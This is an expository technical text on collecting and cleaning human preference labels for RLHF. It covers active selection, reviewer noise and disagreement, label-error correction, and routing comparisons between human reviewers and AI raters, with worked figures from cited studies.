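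How each team used the labels may also matter. DeepMind's rule, like InfoMax in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, picks pairs whose winner is uncertain, regardless of how good the two answers are. In DPO, a label on such a pair would train the policy directly, even if both answers were poor. Asghari and colleagues used the uncertain pairs mainly to train the reward model. For each labelled prompt, the policy learned from the labelled pair and from the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest. It then learned from high- and low-scoring answers to a second, unlabelled prompt. When the team trained the policy without a reward model, their best result was well short of their online method.

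Oh and colleagues argue instead that modern language models already know so much from pretraining that they need only a little steering, which almost any pair of their answers will provide. Their explanation would fit the early success of Active Preference Learning with pre-2024 models that had under a billion parameters. It doesn't fit the DeepMind result well, since that policy was larger than any of theirs and was also extensively pretrained. Stronger models may benefit less from selection, but the benefit doesn't always disappear.

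Both studies used simulated reviewers, so this alone can't explain why their results disagree, but it does make both results less certain. DeepMind's simulator makes random errors, but they follow the same Bradley-Terry formula that the reward model assumes, which is about the easiest kind of error to learn from. People get tired, apply different standards and take longer over some pairs than others. If the pairs an ensemble's models disagree on are also the ones people find hardest, selection will reduce reviewers' hours by a smaller proportion than it reduces labels, but neither study can show whether that happens.

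The cost of computing matters less than one would expect from the figure of 20.2, at least when people supply the labels. The extra 172 seconds per cycle would cost about 19 cents on a processor rented at $4 an hour, while a careful 15-minute judgment costs $21.50 at the average pay that Mercor claims. Even if each cycle produced only one label, selection would add less than 1% to the cost of that label. A much larger policy would raise the cost of selection, but that cost is normally spread over many labels per cycle. With a cheap AI rater, skipping selection and buying more random labels could make more sense. Muldrew and colleagues explicitly assume the opposite, that labels cost more than training, so their method retrains the policy from its starting point after every batch.

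The figure also depends on the method. DeepMind's random baseline also generates 16 answers per prompt, so selection adds only the small networks, which increase the number of parameters by less than 5%. Even a small addition is wasted when selection saves no labels, as happened in most of the combinations that Oh and colleagues tested.

### Changing what the policy writes

A selection rule can choose only among the answers a policy has already written. If all 16 replies to the nervous speaker are warm and wordy, no rule can find out whether people would prefer a short one. Exploration bonuses address this by changing the training itself:

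training objective = fit to the labels so far + α × exploration bonus

The bonus rewards the policy for moving towards answers we have learned little about from past comparisons, and α sets the strength of the bonus. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) calculate the bonus from the labelled pairs, making it larger when two answers differ in ways that few earlier pairs did.

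One study compared a new bonus with plain online DPO and two older bonuses, using the same starting model, AI rater and number of training rounds. On prompts like those in training, plain DPO had a win rate of 72.5%, the older bonuses 72.9% and 73.2%, and the new one 74.1%. On a broader set of prompts, win rates ranged from 91.2% to 92.8%. The gain was larger on AlpacaEval 2, where the new bonus scored 41.6 and plain DPO 36.1.

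The comparison is well controlled, but the gains on the first two measures depend on the value of α. When Zhang and colleagues doubled α, the win rates fell to 72.4% and 89.6%, both slightly below plain DPO. A developer who doesn't have enough human reviewers to test several values might get no benefit.

### When random sampling must fail

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, proved that sampling prompts at random can leave a policy with a large error that selecting them could avoid. Their example depends on having many more prompts than labels and on one prompt being unusual.

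Suppose there are 10,000 prompts and reviewers can label 200. People value both warmth and accuracy. On 9,999 prompts, the better answer is warmer and the two answers are equally accurate. On the remaining prompt, the better answer is more accurate but less warm. The probability that 200 random draws miss this prompt is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^200 = 98%

The labels then show only that people like warmth. A reward model fitted to them puts all its weight on warmth and gives the wrong answer the higher score on the unusual prompt. More labels on the common prompts would not correct this, because those labels contain no information about accuracy.

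Das and colleagues propose Active Preference Optimization, which selects the prompt and response pair whose reward gap is most uncertain given the differences that earlier pairs have covered. After one label on a common prompt, the unusual prompt has the highest uncertainty, so the method would select it within its first two questions. This works only if the model already represents accuracy separately from warmth.

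The proof measures loss on the worst prompt. With the reward gap it uses, the policy loses about 9.2 points on the unusual prompt and nothing on the others, an average loss of 0.0009 points per prompt. A test of average quality would not detect this loss. The theorem is therefore compatible with the finding that random sampling is hard to beat on win rate, and it matters most when a rare mistake is dangerous. If dangerous medical errors make up 1% of feedback, a random review of 200 items a day will miss them all on about 13% of days, rising to 98% of days if they make up 0.01%.

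Das and colleagues also proved a bound on their method's worst-case loss. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels. But it includes a factor that can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards. In their example the rewards are large, so the bound guarantees very little, even though the method would solve the problem almost immediately.

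Their experiments are less persuasive than the proof. In one, a reward model for film reviews was more accurate with 5% of the labels than a random baseline with 40%, but a sentiment classifier supplied the labels rather than people. In the other, on dialogue, they built a training set with extra near-ties, or pairs with a small reward gap, which made up about 43% of the available data and 56% of the training set. The researchers say that random sampling is more likely to do badly on such data, so its 60-to-40 loss doesn't show how it would do on ordinary data.

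### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Researchers had similar doubts about selection before anyone applied it to modern language models. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested three selection rules on four text classification datasets. In 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and training-set size, at least one rule beat random sampling. But a developer has to pick a rule before seeing the results, and a given rule beat random sampling only 60.9% of the time. Selection improved results more consistently on another task, finding names of people and places in text.

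The selected data also often failed to give other models an advantage over random data. In the classification tests, a different model trained on the selected data beat one trained on random data in only 37.5% of cases. This is a concern for preference data because developers often keep a dataset longer than the model that helped to collect it. A comparison that tests only the first policy therefore omits part of the downside of selection.

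The random baseline should start from the same model as the selection rule and use the same training method, number of updates and schedule for collecting labels. It should also draw from the same pool, so if the selection rule chooses among 16 answers, random sampling should too. Both need equal tuning effort. Asghari and colleagues meet most of these conditions when they compare their two online methods, but fewer when they compare selection with offline RLHF.

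Tests with human reviewers should give both methods the same number of paid hours, rather than the same number of labels, if some labels take longer than others. They should also count the cost of computing. If selected comparisons take three minutes each and random ones take two, a selection rule that needs 30% fewer labels still uses 5% more of the reviewers' time.

The finished policies then need to be scored by a judge that played no part in training and checked for any loss of general abilities. Gemma-2B's empty replies show what can happen without these checks. The test prompts should include a random sample of what users ask and a separate set of rare and dangerous cases, because an average will hide the kind of failure that Das and colleagues describe. Each method also needs several training runs. In one combination that Oh and colleagues tested, the standard deviation between three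 runs of the same method was 34 percentage points.

Checking a rule this way takes many judgments. Suppose selection produces a policy that wins 53% of direct comparisons against one trained on random labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, developers would need about 2,200 human judgments. Reviewers who together make 200 judgments a day would need 11 days to compare one pair of training runs. Lowell and colleagues point out that the random labels for this test use up the budget that selection was meant to save, and that an early lead may not last. The test is easier to justify for a developer who will collect labels for years than for one who needs a single dataset.

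## Mistakes and real disagreement among reviewers

Google DeepMind's simulated reviewer made only random mistakes. People also make systematic mistakes, and sometimes they disagree without anyone being wrong.

Suppose two reviewers compare the replies to the nervous speaker, and one picks A while the other picks B. One may have pressed the wrong button, may know less about anxiety than the other, or may have picked A out of a habit of favouring longer answers. Or they may want different things, since some people like reassurance and others like to be told what to do. In each case the developers see one vote for A and one for B.

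| Cause of the conflict | What would reveal it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | The reviewer picks the other answer on a second look | Another independent judgment |
| Lack of expertise | The reviewer also fails similar questions whose answers are known | A reviewer who knows the subject |
| Systematic bias | The reviewer's errors lean one way, such as towards length | Clearer instructions, or a correction based on trusted labels |
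| A difference in values | The reviewer gives the same answer again and can defend it | Keeping both views and deciding whom the system should serve |

Label noise usually means labels that differ, by mistake or chance, from what the reviewer would say after careful thought. Only slips fit this definition. A reviewer who can't recognize an invented legal citation, for example, may still miss it after an hour of thought.

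Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add that a reviewer may have no preference and answer only because the task requires it. One person in their data rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Reviewers may also interpret the question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, they can disagree even when each is consistent, and the remedy is to rewrite the question.

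### How often reviewers disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured agreement in two human-labelled datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, and four people compared each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each answer separately. Reviewers favoured different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Agreement, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. On this scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

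The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs to find out why people disagreed. Length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, unclear requests in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%. A pair could have several causes, and the researchers often disagreed about them (their kappa was just under 0.6), so these shares are rough. They still suggest that most of the conflict in these datasets comes from differences in taste.

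Reward models' scores tend not to reflect such disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on majority votes, the gap between the two answers' scores was about as large on contested pairs as on pairs where people agreed. Training on every individual vote didn't fix this. Reward models that predicted a range of scores for each answer were better at identifying contested pairs.

People also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at harm ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, that 100 people had given to three pairs of requests. The requests in each pair had the same meaning but different wording. A person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One reviewer gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Some of the disagreement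 between people must therefore come from individuals whose answers change with the day or the wording.

### When to buy a second opinion

If three reviewers are each right with probability p and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right with probability:

q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

| One reviewer is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
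| 75% | 84.4% | 89.6% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

When reviewers are right 75% of the time, 300 judgments can produce either 300 labels with 75% accuracy or 100 labels, each decided by a majority vote of three, with 84.4% accuracy. If reviewers are right only 60% of the time, using three votes per label instead of one raises accuracy by less than five percentage points, and reaching about 85% takes 25 votes per label. If most reviewers get a kind of question wrong, extra votes make the label more likely to be wrong.

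Developers can get the same result as a majority vote of three reviewers with fewer judgments by asking the third reviewer only when the first two disagree. If each reviewer is right 75% of the time, this takes an average of 2.375 judgments per item, so 300 judgments cover 126 items instead of 100.

In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) studied whether to label a new item or relabel an existing one. They added random errors to the labels in 12 classification datasets and trained decision trees on the results. On a mushroom dataset with 100 examples and labels that were right 60% of the time, relabelling those examples improved the model more than adding new ones. With 50 examples and 80% accuracy, adding new ones was better. Relabelling is the better choice when labels are poor and more examples would improve the model little. It is also better more often when each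 new example is expensive to prepare.

Later papers differ on when to label an item more than once. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) concludes that it is better to label many items once if reviewers' quality is above a threshold and items are cheap. *ActiveLab* (2023), which chooses between new items and repeat labels, found that relabelling appeared vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong. But its pool held only 1,500 unlabelled items, whereas a policy can write new answers at almost no cost, which favours fresh comparisons for general training. A second opinion makes more sense when a particular label matters, as with a dangerous medical answer.

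Sheng and colleagues also tested ways to choose items for relabelling. In the long run, giving every item the same number of votes worked better than choosing the items with the most evenly split votes. Under the second method, the new labels kept going to a few split items, and unanimous mistakes were never corrected. An even split also doesn't always mean the answer is in doubt. If reviewers are better than chance, the majority is almost surely right on an item with 600 votes for A and 400 for B, but there is more doubt about an item with three votes for A and none for B.

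Their better measure starts with no assumption about reviewers' accuracy and calculates the probability that the majority is wrong. This is 31% after a two-to-one vote, 6% after three to none and practically zero after 600 to 400. They combined it with the model's own uncertainty:

score = √(label uncertainty × model uncertainty)

When labels were 60% accurate, models trained this way averaged 79.5% accuracy, compared with 73.7% when every item got the same number of votes. Using model uncertainty alone gave 78.8% accuracy but did worse than equal voting on two datasets.

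All these results assume that reviewers err independently, are equally reliable and find every item equally hard. When some reviewers are more reliable than others, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best reviewer. If three reviewers err independently and are right 95%, 75% and 55% of the time, their majority is right 86.4% of the time, so the developers would do better to ask only the best one. Shared bias is worse, because three reviewers who all favour long answers will agree on the longer answer even when it is wrong. And if 60% of people really prefer answer A, collecting more votes only gives a more precise estimate of that split.

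### Estimating reliability without known answers

To find the best reviewer, developers could plant questions with known answers, but each of these uses reviewer time. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates from the votes alone. They had medical records in mind, where a patient's true answer may never be available. A common way to run the method is:

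1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at the right answer to each item.
2. For each reviewer, estimate how often they give each label when each answer is right.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to reviewers with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose one reviewer who is right 90% of the time picks A, and two who are right 60% of the time pick B. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, so A is 80% likely to be right, even though a majority vote would choose B.

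The method needs reviewers who judge many of the same items. It can also settle on a poor solution. If most reviewers share a bias, it will rate the unbiased ones as unreliable.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied it to preference comparisons. Their method estimates whether the true answer to each comparison is A, B or a tie, and leaves out the ties. It then gives each remaining comparison a weight in DPO that depends on how far reliable reviewers agree:

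weight = ½ × (tanh(1 − H) + 1)

H is the entropy, in bits, of the votes, with each vote weighted by the reviewer's reliability. A unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88. A three-to-two split among equally reliable reviewers gets 0.51, so it still counts for more than half as much.

The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MultiPref, which had 227 reviewers. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% with ordinary DPO to 46.6% with their method. It was 42.5% without the reliability estimates and 45.4% without the weights, so most of the gain came from deciding which answer won and which pairs to leave out. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model improved slightly on AlpacaEval 2, but its Arena-Hard score fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

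The method classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when every vote counted equally. Huang and colleagues describe the extra ties as noisy samples, but MultiPref is one of the datasets in which Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreement to taste. The better scores show that leaving out contested pairs can help a policy on these benchmarks, but they aren't evidence that the outvoted reviewers are less reliable.

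### Finding suspect labels

Most comparisons in a large dataset have only one label, so there are no other votes to check it against. Developers can instead ask what the label does to the model. They collect a small trusted set of careful judgments and use an influence function, which estimates how the reward model's error on that set would change if one training label counted slightly more:

influence = −gᵀH⁻¹v

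Here v is the gradient of the loss on the label, the direction in which small changes to the model's parameters raise that loss fastest. g is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set, and H (a matrix here, not entropy) describes how the training loss curves. Giving the label more weight moves the parameters in the direction −H⁻¹v, and multiplying by g shows how that movement changes the loss on the trusted set. A positive result means that the label makes the model worse on that set. This calculation avoids retraining the model once for every label.

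*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 15,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons. One experiment reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers, and another reversed 4.2% to favour sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree with the user. The trusted sets contained 2,629 comparisons won by short, helpful answers and 171 won by helpful answers without flattery.

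The detection measure is the chance that a randomly chosen reversed label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unreversed one. Guessing would give 0.5. Influence functions reached 0.80 for length bias and 0.71 for sycophancy, while other methods, including ones based on the reward model's own confidence, reached about 0.6. A label that the reward model finds unlikely is therefore much weaker evidence of bias than a label that damages performance on trusted examples.

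Min and colleagues also looked for mistakes in the original human labels. People checked the 100 labels with the most harmful influence on the short-answer set and judged 47 to be wrong, 38 right and 15 ties. In a random 100, they judged 13 to be wrong. Checking the most harmful labels first therefore found more than three times as many mistakes for the same number of checks, which is useful to developers who can check only a limited number. But automatically reversing all 100 would have corrected 47 labels and spoiled 38, so a high score for harmful influence is a reason to recheck a label rather than delete it.

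Which labels count as suspect depends on the trusted set. Length bias was detectable with as few as 50 trusted examples, but the score fell to 0.62 when the examples came from HelpSteer2 instead of Anthropic's data. If everyone who made the trusted set likes brisk replies, every label from someone who likes warm ones could be flagged.

### Correcting the loss for mistakes

Developers may know roughly how many labels are wrong without knowing which. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the loss to allow for this. If a fraction ε of labels are reversed at random, they use:

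corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss on the label − ε × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose A is the better answer, the model gives it a 73% chance of winning, and 20% of labels are wrong. With a correct label, the ordinary loss would be 0.31. The corrected loss is −0.02 when the reviewer picks A and 1.65 when the reviewer picks B. Since the reviewer picks A 80% of the time, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss with correct labels.

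The correction removes the average effect of the mistakes but cannot recover the information lost to them. Chowdhury and colleagues proved a bound on the policy's error that grows with 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the share of labels that are wrong, and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. If 25% of labels are wrong, keeping the same bound takes four times as many labels as it would with no mistakes. If 40% are wrong, it takes 25 times as many.

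By this measure, 300 single labels give a bound roughly 20% lower than 100 majority labels at 75% accuracy, and roughly 15% lower at 60%. This suggests that one label per comparison is better when the loss is corrected and there are plenty of similar new comparisons to label. The decision trees that did better with relabelling had no such correction.

The formula assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong and that developers know the error rate, though in practice they tune it by testing different values. Later methods estimate reliability for each comparison. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) ignores a label whose estimated chance of being reversed is 50% and can train the model toward the opposite preference when the chance is higher. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its method had smaller errors in simulations than the uniform correction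 when both were tuned on clean data. Such data may be hard to get if reviewers disagree about which labels are correct.

The correction does most harm when it treats a difference in values as error. If 70% of reviewers prefer the warm reply, 30% prefer the brisk one and nobody makes a mistake, setting the error rate ε to 0.3 gives an estimated true preference of (0.7 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.6) = 100% for the warm reply, which leaves out the minority entirely.

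### What a filter removes

Filters that remove reviewers can also treat real disagreement as error. Suppose a fifth of reviewers have values that lead them to disagree with the majority on 30% of items. A filter based only on agreement cannot distinguish them from reviewers who share the majority's values but get 30% of items wrong, because both groups agree with the majority 70% of the time.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how often this happens. They used two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified the careless reviewers. In one, 19 of the 123 people who judged the safety of 350 items were careless. The researchers ranked everyone with three standard measures of reliability and removed the lowest-ranked. These filters often removed people who disagreed instead of those who were careless. They worked best when they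 removed less than 5% of reviewers. When they removed more, the average label moved away from the average among genuine reviewers.

The filters failed partly because they were based on the assumption that careless people answer at random. Most careless reviewers looked much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with the majority more often than a thoughtful dissenter does. Few datasets keep the answers of people who failed quality checks, so the evidence comes from only these two, but both cover opinions like those in preference data.

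Rare expertise is at risk for the same reason. If one reviewer in five recognises that a case cited in a legal brief doesn't exist, the other four will outvote them. If this happens often, Dawid and Skene's method will also lower the expert's estimated reliability. Developers can avoid this by checking the citation and by testing reviewers on questions with established answers in their own field.

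Consistency is a fairer test of reviewers than agreement, since a person with unusual views can still be consistent, but selecting for it may favour strict reviewers as well as careful ones. A reviewer who rates nearly every request close to 100 for harm has little room for inconsistency. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent reviewers from a dataset on harmful requests, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half had rated requests 13 points less harmful on average than the other half. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent reviewers would improve a reward model.

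If developers know which groups reviewers belong to, they can estimate a separate answer for each group. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested a method for doing this, NUTMEG, in a simulation with 150 reviewers, 20% of whom belonged to a minority group. As the groups disagreed on more items, Dawid and Skene's method and four others became steadily worse at recovering the minority's answers. NUTMEG recovered most of them and lost little accuracy on the majority's. However, it assumes that all members of a group would give the same answer if they were trying, and developers have to choose the groups. Even within one profession, reviewers can disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental-health experts gave different ratings because they held different clinical philosophies, which averaging the ratings cannot reconcile.

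The objection to filtering is therefore sound when the filter relies only on agreement. Developers can still remove the few reviewers who fail several independent checks, and use disagreement to decide which labels to recheck.

### Whose preferences a limited budget learns

Even with no filter, a selection rule determines whose preferences the system learns, because it directs reviewers' time to some people's questions and not others'. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice explicit. An AI rater predicts which answer each person would prefer, and human labels replace 20% of its predictions. The rater is less accurate for some people, so they have more to gain from human labels.

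The study measured the results for everyone, for the 10% whose preferences the data represented worst, and for a random 10% standing in for users whom an application wants to put first. Its rule, called welfare-aware preference acquisition, scores each possible question approximately as:

score = expected reduction in error × group weight × (current accuracy + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Three other AI models help estimate the expected reduction. Accuracy is one minus the average squared error of the predictions. Current accuracy makes no difference when ρ is 1, but when ρ is −5, a question for someone at 77% accuracy counts about 1.6 times as much as an equally useful question for someone at 87%. The system picks the question with the highest score, updates that person's estimated accuracy and picks again.

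The results for a collection of simulated people from Africa were typical of the four main regional collections:

| How the 20% were chosen | Everyone | Worst-represented 10% | Priority 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| BAL-PM | 87.0 | 83.4 | 86.4 |
| New rule, equal weights and ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| New rule, double weight for the priority group and ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

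When Ding and colleagues doubled the priority group's weight and lowered ρ below 1, the group's accuracy rose by four points and average accuracy fell only a little. Accuracy also fell slightly for the worst-represented people, although the lower ρ was meant to help them. When the researchers doubled the weight but left ρ at 1, the priority group received more than a third of all the labels, and accuracy fell more for people outside it.

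They then trained policies on the mixed labels with DPO. With the priority settings, the new rule recovered 75% to 86% of the average accuracy gap between training on only AI labels and training on only the dataset's true labels. BAL-PM recovered 50% to 59%. The gap was small, so the new rule beat BAL-PM by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

Changing the priorities had even less effect on the policies. In tests on two collections, no group of people whose preferences were in the training data had a result that varied by more than 0.13 points across four settings. Most of the benefit came from finding the AI rater's mistakes, whoever they affected. The "human" labels were synthetic preferences written for fictional people, so the study cannot show whether real minority groups would notice a difference in the answers they receive.

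## Sending each item to a human or an AI rater

Ding and colleagues left most labels to an AI rater and used human labels where they expected its predictions to be worst. Developers can do the same with any set of items. The AI rater labels everything cheaply, and people replace its labels on a small share. Deciding who labels each item is known as routing, and its effect is easy to calculate:

change in accuracy = share of items sent to people × (human accuracy on those items − AI accuracy on those items)

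Suppose an AI rater is right on 90% of items and people are right on 80%. If developers send a random tenth of the items to people, overall accuracy falls by 0.1 × 10 = 1 percentage point. But on the tenth where the AI rater is least confident, it may be right only 60% of the time and people 75%. Sending that tenth to people raises overall accuracy by 1.5 points.

People can therefore improve the labels even if they are worse raters overall, as long as the AI rater is less confident where it makes more mistakes and people are right more often than the AI rater on the items they receive. If the AI rater's confidence is calibrated, a reviewer is worth asking about an item when their chance of being right is higher than the AI rater's, which is the same rule as in the choice between warm and brisk styles.

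### A test on fact-checking

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested routing at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's assistant gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 remaining runs rated a sentence accurate, the verdict would be "accurate" with 61% confidence.

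The researchers also recruited 475 people online to check the same sentences without help. Each sentence got five or six ratings on average, and the majority vote became the human label. In the routing test, human labels replaced the AI rater's labels for the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62% or lower.

| Who supplied the labels | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 sentences |
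|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI rater, with people on the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI rater, with people who saw evidence on the 280 | 91.3% | 84.5% |

Routing worked because the AI rater's accuracy fell much further than people's on the 280 sentences. On the other 1,638, it was right about 92% of the time. Sending people 280 random sentences instead would have lowered overall accuracy to about 86.7%. (An appendix to the paper puts people's overall accuracy at 84.7%, which is still below the AI rater's.)

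Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on, so 89.3% may be slightly too high. But a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI rater alone, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

The 280 sentences were about 15% of the total. At that rate, an assistant that receives 10,000 items a day would send about 1,460 to human reviewers, seven times as many as they can handle. Developers whose reviewers can only take a fixed number of items need to rank the items and send the top ones, rather than send every item that meets a threshold.

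Roboticists had already faced this problem. In ThriftyDAgger (2021), a robot asks a person to take over when its situation is unfamiliar or it seems likely to fail. The method sets the thresholds for both conditions to fit a budget for the person's time. When there are many robots and few supervisors, Fleet-DAgger (2022) ranks the robots by how much they need help and assigns people to those at the top.

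### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the AI rater could help the people who rated sentences in its place. This was risky because the AI's verdict was wrong on nearly 40% of those sentences. The researchers divided reviewers among ten versions of the task, with about 72 people in each. One version gave no help. Each of the others showed either some combination of search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, or two AI arguments for opposite verdicts.

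| What reviewers saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences | When the AI verdict was right | When the AI verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI rater | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

These are averages for individual reviewers, before any majority vote, and the 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. Reviewers who saw the reasoning and verdicts tended to follow them even when the verdicts were wrong. Quotations helped when the AI verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because a reviewer can find the right answer in evidence that the AI rater misread. Reviewers were least accurate, at 64.9%, when they saw the two opposing arguments, though this was not significantly worse than with no help.

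The 91.3% result came from a larger test of search results and quotations. Reviewers completed 14.8 ratings an hour, so judging the 280 sentences with five or six ratings each would take about 100 hours. This would give about 70 more correct labels than the AI rater alone, or one for every hour and a half.

Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier tests could take part again. In a third wave, more experienced reviewers working without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, compared with 75.1% at the start. Routing to these reviewers gave 90.3% accuracy without help and 90.5% with evidence, so the evidence no longer made much difference. Showing them everything, including the verdict and the AI rater's confidence, lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

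The comparison between separate groups is therefore better evidence for the value of quotations, which raised accuracy by six points among less experienced reviewers. Developers who give reviewers AI help should keep sending some items to reviewers without it. Otherwise they won't notice when the help stops working or starts to do harm.

### Looking for labels that don't fit

An AI rater's labels can also reveal likely mistakes when one of them conflicts with the pattern in the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used such conflicts to decide which comparisons people should judge. Their method works as follows:

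1. A general-purpose language model labels every comparison, using a description of the task and the criteria for a good answer.
2. The developers train a reward model on those labels.
3. The reward model scores both answers in each comparison. The developers subtract the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and sort the comparisons by the result. A large positive gap means that the reward model agrees strongly with the label, and a negative gap means that it disagrees.
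4. The developers look for two bends in the sorted curve. They trust the labels above the upper bend, called the elbow, and treat those below the lower bend, called the knee, as suspect.
5. At the very bottom, where the reward model disagrees most strongly, the method reverses labels without human review. People start judging just above this region.
6. The developers train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that look reliable. Then they return to step 3.

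The researchers ran this process on a random quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the whole dataset. On Anthropic's human comparisons, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate. With human labels on 6% of the data, the reward model reached 89.6% on test comparisons. On Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%. They then trained policies with DPO and measured how often each beat its starting version, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge:

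| Labels used for DPO | Anthropic's comparisons | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on a random 6% or 7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with human labels on 6% or 7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Reviewing labels at random does little here because checking 6% of them finds only about 6% of the AI rater's mistakes. But finding more mistakes wasn't enough on its own. In a test that started with labels from GPT-4o mini, the full method reached 87.7% accuracy after five rounds. Without the steps that repeat human labels and remove doubtful AI labels, it reached 75.8%, almost the same as with no human labels. A few thousand corrections can have little effect on a reward model that also trains on many more labels containing the original mistakes.

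The rule in step 5 is the weakest part of the method. It assumes that a label is wrong if it conflicts strongly with what the reward model has learned, but the reward model learned from the AI rater. Suppose the AI rater usually prefers longer answers but correctly chooses a short one in one comparison. The reward model has learned the preference for length, so it scores the short answer 4 points below the long one, a gap of −4. The method sets the cutoff for automatic reversal at the negative of the elbow, so if the elbow is at +3, the cutoff is −3. The method therefore replaces the correct label with a wrong one, and no person reviews the change.

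Min and colleagues had people check the 100 labels that seemed to harm their reward model most, and 38 were correct. They used a different measure on different labels, but their finding is a good reason to have people check a sample of the reversals. The published experiments don't test the reversal rule separately, so its contribution to the result is unknown.

Some of the "human" labels in these experiments had been changed. Before the tests, the researchers trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those it disagreed with, 25% of Anthropic's comparisons and 20% of the Reddit summaries. They argued that the originals contained many mistakes, and policies trained on the altered labels did win more often (55.7% against 51.0% on Anthropic's data, and 60.2% against 59.4% on the summaries). But the altered labels are easier for a reward model to predict, which favours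 a method that relies on a reward model to find mistakes. The 6% to 7% figure is the amount of human labelling needed to recover these altered labels. With fresh judgments from real reviewers, who make mistakes and disagree, it could take more.

### Learning from a biased AI rater

Developers sometimes try to correct an AI rater's bias by comparing its labels with human labels on a typical set of items. This correction can fail when a selection rule chooses unusual items. For example, an AI rater might overestimate the longer answer's chance of winning by 10 percentage points in casual chat and underestimate it by 10 points in legal questions. These errors average out to zero in an even mixture of the two, but if the selection rule picks legal questions 80% of the time, the average error is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6 points.

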